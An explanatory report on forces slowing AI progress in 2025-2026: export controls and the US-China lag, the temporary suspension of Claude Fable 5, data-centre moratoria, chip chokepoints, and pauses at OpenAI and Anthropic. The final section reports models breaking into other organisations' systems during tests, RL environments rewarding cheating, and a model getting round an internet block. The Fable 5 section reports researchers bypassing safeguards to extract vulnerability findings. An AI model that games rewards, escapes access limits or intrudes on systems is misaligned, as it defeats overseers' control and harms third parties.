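*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists 500 AI supercomputers. As of March 2025, about 75 per cent of the computing performance on the list was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. But the list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese operators have reasons not to disclose what they own, so China's real share could be quite different. The shares are also based on location, so a data centre in Malaysia that works entirely for a Chinese company adds nothing to China's share. BIS tried to limit this kind of renting in November 2026.

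The gap looks wider in Epoch AI's estimates of the computing that went into training individual models.

| Model | Country | Released in 2025 | Training compute (10<sup>24</sup> operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | United States | February | 350 | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | China | March | 3.4 | 136.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | China | July | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August | 4.9 | 139.6 |
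| GPT-5 | United States | August | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November | 4.2 | 145.1 |

xAI used about 100 times as much computing to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for V3, yet Grok 3 scored only 2 points higher. GPT-5 took about 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 5 points higher. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. All these estimates leave out the experiments that come before training and the machines that serve customers afterwards, where a shortage of chips may hurt just as much.

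### Measuring the lag backwards and forwards

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had lagged the frontier by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

These are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, so it depends on a forecast. The blogger scaling01 estimated both lags after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

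Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score was 155.5, with a 90 per cent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That placed it slightly above GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released 5.3 months earlier, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier. Its backward-looking lag was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Trend lines through the best American and Chinese models gave a longer lag of 6.1 months.

To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 started from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, and estimated its score at 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the American model appeared, with a 90 per cent interval of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Moonshot's own trend would reach that score after about 8.6 months.

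The backward-looking lag depends on how fast the leader has been improving, and the forward-looking lag on how fast the follower will improve. The two would be equal if both countries improved at the same steady speed. Suppose the follower is 7 points behind. If the leader has been gaining 14 points a year, it passed the follower's level 6 months ago. If the follower gains only 12 points a year, it will need 7 months to reach the leader's present level. A sudden jump at the frontier also lengthens the forward-looking lag but doesn't change the backward-looking one.

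The choice of test matters even more. Kimi K3 trailed by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up more than half of that index's weight, and scaling01 considers it a measure more of everyday usefulness than of general ability. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but these included no serious mathematics or cybersecurity tests. On FrontierMath, Epoch's hard mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

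The estimates of a 4.4 to 5.3 month lag come from one blogger in the first days after Kimi K3's release, and they describe only China's best model at the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an earlier Chinese flagship about half Kimi K3's size, scored noticeably lower on the Artificial Analysis index. Still, the estimates fall within the range Epoch had already found, so Kimi K3 is weak evidence that the lag has shrunk and no evidence that it has grown.

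### Why a steady lag is hard to interpret

The controls may be working even though China's lag in months has not clearly grown since 2023. To keep the lag steady, China had to improve as fast as the frontier, which sped up in 2024 from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15. A seven-month lag was therefore a capability gap of 4.7 points at the earlier rate and 8.8 points at the later one, almost double.

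A steady lag is also what one would expect if the controls held China to a constant fraction of American computing power. Suppose compute in both countries doubles every seven months, as the world's capacity has been doing, and the follower has a fifth as much as the leader. The follower must double its compute about 2.3 times to reach the leader's present level:

delay = log<sub>2</sub>(5) × 7 months ≈ 16 months

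The delay stays at 16 months as long as the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's stays constant. A new control that halved the follower's compute would add seven months to the delay, but only once. The delay would keep growing only if controls made the follower's compute grow more slowly than the leader's.

The measured lag is much shorter than 16 months, so computing power can't be the only factor. Chinese developers may use each chip more efficiently, and they also learn from American research and sometimes train on American models' outputs.

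The hardest problem is that nobody knows what the lag would have been without the controls. Chinese developers might have closed it to two months, in which case the controls set them back five, or they might have stayed seven months behind anyway, in which case the controls made no difference to the lag. The graph would look the same either way. Epoch's lag figures start in 2023, after the first rules, so they offer no comparison from before the controls. Researchers could compare Italy with its neighbours during the ChatGPT ban, but they have no country similar to China that kept its access to American chips.

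The controls also took time to have their full effect. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October 2023, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 of these chips to train the V3 model it released at the end of 2024. A restriction on chips may therefore take a year or more to affect models.

### Did scarcity slow China or make it more efficient?

The best evidence that the controls hurt is the trouble Chinese companies have taken to get round them. They have rented chips abroad, and American officials have said that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained models on banned Blackwell chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers used Blackwell hardware. Companies that could do as well with Chinese-made chips would have little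 reason to take such risks.

Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in getting it relaxed, so his complaint is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the companies' behaviour. None of this evidence shows how large the setback was. Smuggling shows that buyers valued the chips, but it also restored some of the lost computing.

Those who think the controls backfired point to what Chinese engineers achieved with less. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, so DeepSeek redesigned its training to send less data between chips. Epoch's figures partly support this view. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took almost the same amount of computing to train, and Qwen3 scored nearly 6 points higher. But gpt-oss-120b was a small model that OpenAI gave away, not its best, and the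 uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap slightly.

Efficiency also does less to close the gap than its admirers suppose, because DeepSeek published its methods and an American laboratory with ten times as many chips can use them too. A published method that doubles what each chip can do leaves the ratio between the two countries unchanged. And if some of the admired models were in fact trained on smuggled Blackwell chips, scarcity explains less of their efficiency.

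Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that shutting out American chipmakers would help their Chinese competitors, Financial Express reports. He was defending his own sales, but Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that it also sees a protected home market as useful. China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, though, so the controls can't be the only reason for that ambition. The limits on chip-making machinery also restrict how many advanced chips China can produce.

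The two cases are compatible, because a shortage can hold Chinese developers back now and help Chinese chipmakers later. On the evidence so far, the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody can say whether by weeks or many months.

The controls' effect on the world as a whole is easier to estimate. Their scope within China was fairly broad, because companies use the same chips for research, training and serving customers. But Nvidia can still sell those chips in other countries. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that it would not affect total revenue, because other customers were already waiting. If she is right, nearly all the computing moves elsewhere, so in the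 formula for the world's loss, the share that leaks is close to 1 and the loss is close to zero.

Some of that computing presumably goes to American laboratories, so the controls may even have slightly sped up progress at the frontier. The chips stored in Hong Kong are an exception, since nobody is using them.

A single restriction would delay progress by a fixed amount if growth otherwise stayed the same. But the US government has kept revising the limits as chips improve, and China stays confined to chips one or two generations old. That could lower China's rate of progress for as long as the policy lasts, if smuggling, renting and domestic production don't make up for the restrictions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the new curbs among the strains on relations between the two governments, and China's Ministry of Commerce has threatened countermeasures.

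### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

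The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export, called a "deemed export". The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, who were still allowed to use them under the order. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available worldwide.

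The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order kept little from foreign attackers, though Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in bringing the model back. Some reports linked the order to fears that a Chinese group would exploit the flaw, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this claim rests on anonymous sources.

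On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. The controls lasted 18 days, though news reports vary from two weeks (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) to three.

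There is no sign that any training stopped. The order concerned access to two finished models. While the controls were in force, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller system that blocks dangerous requests. Its foreign employees presumably worked less efficiently without the company's best model, but they could still use the older ones. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Even then, developers could have kept training models.

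The order therefore restricted use, and its direct effect was a fixed delay of 18 days. It reached unusually far for a rule made by one government because Anthropic could not sort users by nationality. Italy's ban on ChatGPT, by contrast, stayed within Italy because OpenAI could sort users by internet address. Even if all work at the frontier had stopped for those 18 days, the Epoch Capabilities Index would have been only about 0.7 points lower than otherwise, too little to notice.

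Later effects could be larger. Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and this testing may delay each release. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). scaling01 suspects that American laboratories were holding back their most capable models in July because of legal uncertainty.

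Such delays would also distort the measured lag between the two countries, which is the time from an American model's public release to the release of a Chinese model that matches it. If American companies delay their releases by a month, the lag will appear a month shorter, even if developers in both countries have worked at the same speed.

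## Data centres that can move and chip plants that cannot

Export controls limit who may buy AI chips, but governments can also restrict the data centres that house the chips or the factories that make them. In 2026 hundreds of American towns, counties and states restricted new data centres, but they seem to have delayed only a small part of planned construction. A halt in Taiwanese chip production would delay far more, because most leading AI chips are made in Taiwan and other countries would need years to replace that production.

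### The Texas pauses

Texas has about a quarter of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate in Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026). On 3 August 2026 its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the state's main electricity grid. The grid's operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by suspending Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users, and it stopped giving data centres that draw 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

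Many of the projects covered by the Texas grid pause existed only on paper. Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) puts the requests for power at 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of them from data centres, while demand on the Texas grid has never gone much above 90 gigawatts. The state's chief utility regulator had said in June that much of the requested load would never arrive. Developers sometimes request power at several sites for one project, and a 2025 Texas law makes them disclose such duplicates. In September ERCOT kept 362 projects in Batch Zero, totalling about 194 gigawatts, and excluded 373 others that had asked for about 302.

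The grid pause did not apply to the projects closest to completion. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three exemptions: data centres under construction that already had approval to connect, those that generate their own power, and those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. Epoch AI estimates that the last two of eight buildings at Abilene, where Oracle is building a campus for OpenAI's Stargate project, came online around 1 November, in the middle of the pause. Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026) reports that Chevron kept planning a 2.67-gigawatt gas plant to supply Microsoft in West Texas without a grid connection.

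The permit pause was potentially stricter, because a gas plant off the grid still needs an air permit. It lasted only eight weeks, and campaigners found that the agency had cleared some construction permits anyway, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The agency resumed normal permitting on 16 November, and its first data-centre permit after that apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

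The grid pause was still in force at the end of November, with ERCOT's reports due on 10 December. ERCOT would have spent some of those four months checking applications anyway. Mondaq's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026) notes that ERCOT had already planned to verify applications while studying them, and that the governor's order made it finish verifying them first.

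A longer halt may follow. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election and takes office on 19 January 2027, has promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes new protections. A bill that a majority of state senators jointly authored would take effect in September 2027. But Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

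### Loudoun County and Michigan

Loudoun County in Virginia has 245 data centres in operation or under construction and is often called the industry's capital. In autumn 2026 its board stopped accepting applications for new data centres and electrical substations for 12 months, backdated to 15 September, as ServerNews reports in *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок*. The board did this even though the county expects data centres to provide about 40 per cent of its revenue in 2027. The existing buildings keep running, and their owners can still fill them with newer chips.

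The research firm SemiAnalysis checked data centre restrictions across the United States against the records of thousands of projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) summarises the results. Areas with moratoria contained about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity, of which the restrictions were likely to delay 2.3 gigawatts, all in three projects. New York's statewide pause, which Governor Kathy Hochul announced in July, accounted for 0.8 gigawatts of this. Michigan has 45 local moratoria, but they cover almost no planned capacity. By comparison, SemiAnalysis expects American developers to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027.

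Most moratoria only stop officials from accepting new applications, so they cause little delay. They don't cancel existing approvals, and a six-month ban may expire before a developer needs the next one. Some also don't cover the site. A city moratorium could not apply to SpaceX's planned data centre in Brownsville, Texas, because the city had removed the land from its limits. A ban has to come early enough to work. One Pennsylvania township adopted its pause before the developer NorthPoint had applied for a special exception. That pushed local approval into 2027, though NorthPoint is still trying to build there.

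SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of data-centre construction and used AI agents for part of the checking, so an independent count would be useful. Its audit also left out the Texas permit pause. One of its analysts said a strict state ban covering off-grid projects would worry the firm, and named Texas as an example.

### Cancelled, delayed or moved

The research firm Relae counted 16 American data centres stopped by local opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, as McLaren reports in *Data center cancellations double* (2026). The 16 projects represented an estimated $64 billion of planned investment. Local governments formally refused seven and used zoning to block four, and developers withdrew the other five.

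Claims about delays vary more. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* draws on the research firm Sightline, which tracked 777 large projects announced since January 2024. SemiAnalysis replied to similar claims about the United States that its forecast for the end of 2026 had changed in six months by about 1 per cent for data centres that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 per cent for those that other firms build and rent out. Announcing a project is easy, so a count of announced projects will include many that were never likely to open on time. Even so, actual delays are common. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, according to Sightline figures in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

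Goldman Sachs estimated after the election that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. That figure includes projects that already have their permits, so Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* overstates the risk by presenting it as the share that moratoria could delay. In the areas SemiAnalysis examined, moratoria were delaying about 11 per cent of planned capacity.

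These counts stop at cancellation, so it is harder to tell whether blocked projects reappear elsewhere. Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, where it planned four data centres, but in October it promised never to build any there. Amazon needs as much computing as before and presumably will look for another site, though Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026) treats the promise as a sign that the industry is running out of places to go. Alphabet announced a $15 billion data-centre plan in Malaysia the day after the November elections, too soon for the results to have caused it. Stanislav Kazanov, a governance specialist whom Sunnucks interviewed, expects companies to try friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power before they go abroad. He thinks training is more likely to leave the country than services for American users,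 which work better close to those users.

In an essay for the FII Institute, two lawyers compare heavy local AI regulation to squeezing a balloon, which swells somewhere else. How well this describes data centres depends on what is scarcest. If chips are scarcest, blocking one building hardly matters, because its chips go to another. If sites with electricity are scarcest, blocking one may leave the chips in a warehouse and cause a real delay.

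Electricity is becoming scarce. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints* estimates that the United States adds barely 15 gigawatts a year of power that grids can count on, and that spare capacity will fall below zero by 2027. The same firm expects 38 gigawatts of data centres that year, so many will have to supply their own power. Developers have announced about 38 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants in Texas alone, but several of the largest schemes have no customers. A strict moratorium would therefore probably do more damage in 2027 than in 2024, when a blocked developer could find spare power more easily.

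### The proposal for a national halt

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would ban the construction of new data centres anywhere in the country until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Developers could not avoid the ban by moving to another state. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, describes a companion bill that also covers the expansion of existing sites.

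The sponsors anticipated that companies might build abroad instead, so their proposal would restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections, according to Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill Seeking Moratorium on AI Data Centers*. Opponents think other countries would gain anyway. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* calls the plan unilateral disarmament by a country already under cyberattack. The export restrictions would partly address this concern because American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but Chinese companies could still use Chinese-made ones.

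The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would ban the construction of data centres, but companies could still train new models in existing ones. This makes it narrower than the pause in AI development described in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's office. The bill would limit growth in computing, so its effect would be small at first and would increase for as long as the ban lasted.

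In March the bill looked unlikely to pass either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Its prospects have improved somewhat since then. In November, voters in 40 jurisdictions approved nearly all of the data-centre restrictions on their ballots, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium two weeks later. President Trump, who wants more data centres, could still veto the bill.

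### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

No country has yet expelled its AI data centres, but China did something similar to Bitcoin miners in 2021. Miners run specialised computers that make guesses, competing to add entries to Bitcoin's public ledger and earn new coins. The hash rate, the total number of guesses per second, shows roughly how much computing power miners are using worldwide from day to day, but there is no equivalent measure for AI.

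China's government announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021, and provinces shut down mines over the following weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates each country's share of mining from where machines connected to mining pools are located. The table shows its rounded estimates and the approximate global hash rate, in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second.

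| Date in 2021 | China's share | Global hash rate |
|---|---|---|
| May, before the shutdowns | 44% | 180 |
| Early July, the trough | Close to 0 | 90 |
| September | 22% | 140 |
| December | About 20% | 180 |

The world lost half its Bitcoin mining power in about seven weeks and regained it in about five months. If the fall and recovery were roughly steady, the total loss was less than two months' worth of mining at the May rate. The fall was slightly larger than China's recorded share, perhaps because the records understated that share or because a drop in Bitcoin's price led some miners elsewhere to switch off.

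Part of the recovery took place in China itself. In May, China had about 80 of the 180 exahashes and the rest of the world about 100. By December, China had 36 and the rest of the world about 144. Other countries had therefore replaced a little over half of China's initial loss, partly with new machines, and the remainder was running in China again despite the ban. This split is uncertain because miners in China could hide their location. The United States gained the most and became the largest mining country, while Kazakhstan took in so many machines that it ran short of electricity.

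The share that leaks therefore depends on when someone measures it. In July a researcher would have found almost no leakage and concluded that the ban had halved world mining. By December the global hash rate had recovered, although it would probably have been higher without the ban.

### Why AI would move differently

Bitcoin machines are easy to move. Each is about the size of a shoebox, draws around 3 kilowatts and works almost independently of the others, so an owner can put a few hundred in a shipping container and plug them in wherever power is cheap. By contrast, a single rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips weighs over a tonne, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Training a large model also requires tens of thousands of chips to exchange data constantly over fast links, so a cluster split between Texas and Malaysia would be much less useful for training than a whole one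 in either place.

The miners also had an unusually strong reason to move quickly. The Bitcoin network pays out a nearly fixed number of new coins a day, however many machines take part. When half the machines stopped, each remaining one soon earned about twice as many coins. A shortage of AI computing would also encourage new supply by raising the price of renting chips, but it would not necessarily double the owners' income.

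AI depends on skilled people, but most of them don't work at the data centre. Running the Abilene campus takes about 100 people by one estimate, although Oracle has promised 1,000 long-term jobs. Researchers can use the computers from anywhere with a good connection. A company can therefore move its computing without moving its researchers, but it still needs electricians and engineers to build the new site.

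In one respect AI computing is easier to redirect than Bitcoin mining was. China switched off machines that were already running, whereas American moratoria mostly affect buildings that don't exist yet. If the chips have not left the factory, the owner can have them delivered elsewhere, but must find another building with enough power, which can take years if nobody has started one.

### Three chokepoints

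A chokepoint is a supplier or place that much of the world's AI depends on and that cannot be replaced quickly. Three stages of chipmaking fit this description. The shares are recent estimates, and the memory figures are for mid-2025.

| Input | Main suppliers | When a halt would reduce the output of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, about 90% of the most advanced chips | Within a few months |
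| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands, 100% | After a year or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 62%, Micron 21%, Samsung 17% | As soon as stocks run out |

TSMC makes chips designed by other companies, including Nvidia. A rival can buy much of the same equipment, but it has to learn to carry out more than a thousand steps with so few errors that most of the chips work. Even TSMC can't move production quickly. It announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. When that factory began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in late 2025, they still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

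Lithography machines project the pattern of a circuit onto silicon, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML's machines produce this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focus it with some of the smoothest mirrors ever made. Chipmakers began mass production with EUV only in 2019, after about two decades of development. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024. If ASML halted, the effects would be gradual because chipmakers would still have their existing machines, but they could not add much capacity and would eventually run short of spare parts.

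High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips connected by thousands of tiny vertical wires. It supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three companies make nearly all of it, which gives buyers more protection than they have with ASML. But customers can't easily switch suppliers. Samsung, one of the world's largest memory makers, reportedly needed about a year and a half to get one version through Nvidia's tests.

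China's efforts give some idea of how long replacement takes even with a government's full support. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that Huawei built its most advanced AI systems with processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung. It expects China to make large numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s, or later in that decade if other countries also withhold key equipment. The group wants stricter chip controls and treats these dates as rough, but the dates fit ASML's history.

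### A year without Taiwan

*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, contains the most widely quoted estimate of the losses from a halt. It estimates that if Taiwan's contract chipmakers stopped production for a year, electronics companies worldwide would lose about $490 billion in revenue, and that replacing the plants permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. The association represents American chipmakers, which were seeking subsidies at the time, so it had a reason to stress the danger. The estimate also covers chips of every kind, many of which are easier to replace than those used for AI.

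The effect of a halt on AI can be roughly calculated. World computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, so 100 units would normally become about 328 after a year, a gain of 228. If Taiwan's plants provide 90 per cent of that gain, capacity without them would reach only about 123, roughly 10 months behind schedule. The same method gives a comparison with American restrictions on data centres, assuming that the United States installs three quarters of the world's new AI chips, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate of its share in 2024.

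| Restriction in force for one year | World's new capacity lost | Setback after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Local moratoria and New York's pause, as SemiAnalysis counted them | 4.5% | About 10 days |
| A block on all planned capacity in Texas | 19% | About 6 weeks |
| A complete halt of Taiwan's chip plants | 90% | About 10 months |

The first two estimates are probably too high, because they assume that every chip meant for a blocked building stays unused. Companies would install many of them elsewhere, which they could not do with chips that TSMC never made. The Taiwan estimate leaves out stocks and finished chips already on their way to customers, which would ease the shortage in the first months. But it also assumes that production would restart at full speed afterwards, and damaged factories or the loss of their engineers could stretch the delay to several years.

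The number of places that adopt a restriction is therefore a poor measure of how much of the world's AI it affects. More than 300 local moratoria affect less of it than a restriction on a few industrial parks in Taiwan would.

### A shortage is not a winter

A halt in Taiwan's chip production could slow AI everywhere without being an AI winter, because demand for AI would stay the same. Chip prices would distinguish the two. They fall in a winter because customers leave, as happened with Lisp machines after 1987, but rise in a shortage, along with the cost of renting older chips, because buyers compete for the remaining supply.

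The memory shortage that began in late 2025 is a small example. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage, so AI orders left less factory capacity for the memory used in phones and computers. Memory prices rose steeply, and by October 2025 SK Hynix had sold its entire output for 2026. AI companies got less memory than they wanted because factories couldn't make enough to meet demand. Power shortages have had a similar effect, and developers are paying for their own gas plants rather than waiting for a grid connection.

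If TSMC stopped production, AI investment might fall by half simply because there were few chips to buy, and that would wrongly count as a winter under the 50 per cent test.

Customers would still have orders waiting when production resumed, and high prices would attract money for new plants, though even with more money, EUV machines could not be built quickly. A long shortage could still turn into a winter. If enough indebted companies with half-empty data centres went bankrupt, investors might be unwilling to return once chips were available again.

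## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Laws and shortages slow AI companies, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own work. Most of these pauses lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, and none stopped all of a company's work. They probably delayed particular models by weeks, but both companies kept releasing new ones. The available measures are too coarse to show whether frontier AI progress as a whole slowed.

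### What each company stopped

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns from large amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. It does these tasks in "environments", which provide tools such as a browser or a command line. Most of the 2026 pauses concerned RL, because a model that uses real tools during training can do harm long before its release. By August, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

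The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and both companies' later statements. "Alignment" means making a model behave as its developers intend.

| Start in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
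| April | Anthropic: changes to its RL environments | Testing and repair of existing environments | About a month | Some environments rewarded cheating |
| July or August | OpenAI: RL training of its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Agents had broken into another company's systems |
| August | Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments and cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Other RL training | Several weeks for the RL environments | Models had reached real systems during tests |
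| 7 August | OpenAI: parts of GPT-6 Astra's development, and its release | Astra work that met stricter security rules | About four weeks | Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided |
| 20 September | OpenAI: RL training and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests by AI agents | 11 days | A model had got round a block on internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Releases of other models | Still on hold in mid-November | The model needed more time to meet safety standards |
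| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects, product releases | At least six weeks, to January | Better security and alignment; no incident |

OpenAI's first response in July was wider than the two-week pause. In its research clusters, it stopped running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each kind of work resume once it met new security rules. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after the pause had ended. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products had continued.

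Anthropic was also slow to disclose what it had stopped. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its own safeguards. On 31 August it revealed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and had frozen changes to its production environments in April. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the production environments during the freeze. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features.

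During the September pause, OpenAI used AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then patched software and tightened its network restrictions.

### What had resumed by December

OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, and on 1 October it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The models now train without live internet access, using saved copies of web pages instead (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet*, 2026). GPT-6.1 Astra remained on hold, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November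 2026, cites it as an example of a model the company is holding back.

Anthropic had resumed cybersecurity tests and most RL training by the end of August, while some high-risk environments awaited a manual check. The largest stoppage still in force in December was the delay to pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

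Anthropic has also paused some releases until it can detect misuse better, though accounts differ on how many. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes a halt to all general releases of new frontier models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, mentions a pause for only some newer models.

### Releases during the pauses

The companies and their main American rival, Google, released several leading models while parts of this work were on hold.

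| Date in 2026 | Model | What was on hold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Probably some smaller training runs at OpenAI and some RL environments at Anthropic |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Frontier RL training at OpenAI |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), with restricted access at first | Frontier RL training at OpenAI, which resumed the next day |
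| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.1 Astra; Anthropic had already decided to delay pretraining |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | The same |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | The same |

AFP gives the date for GPT-6 Astra, 9to5Google gives the date for Argon, and Tech Trenches gives the dates for Anthropic's models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) gives the date for GPT-6.2. Freedom Bunker, the weakest source, counts Neon as the last of four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

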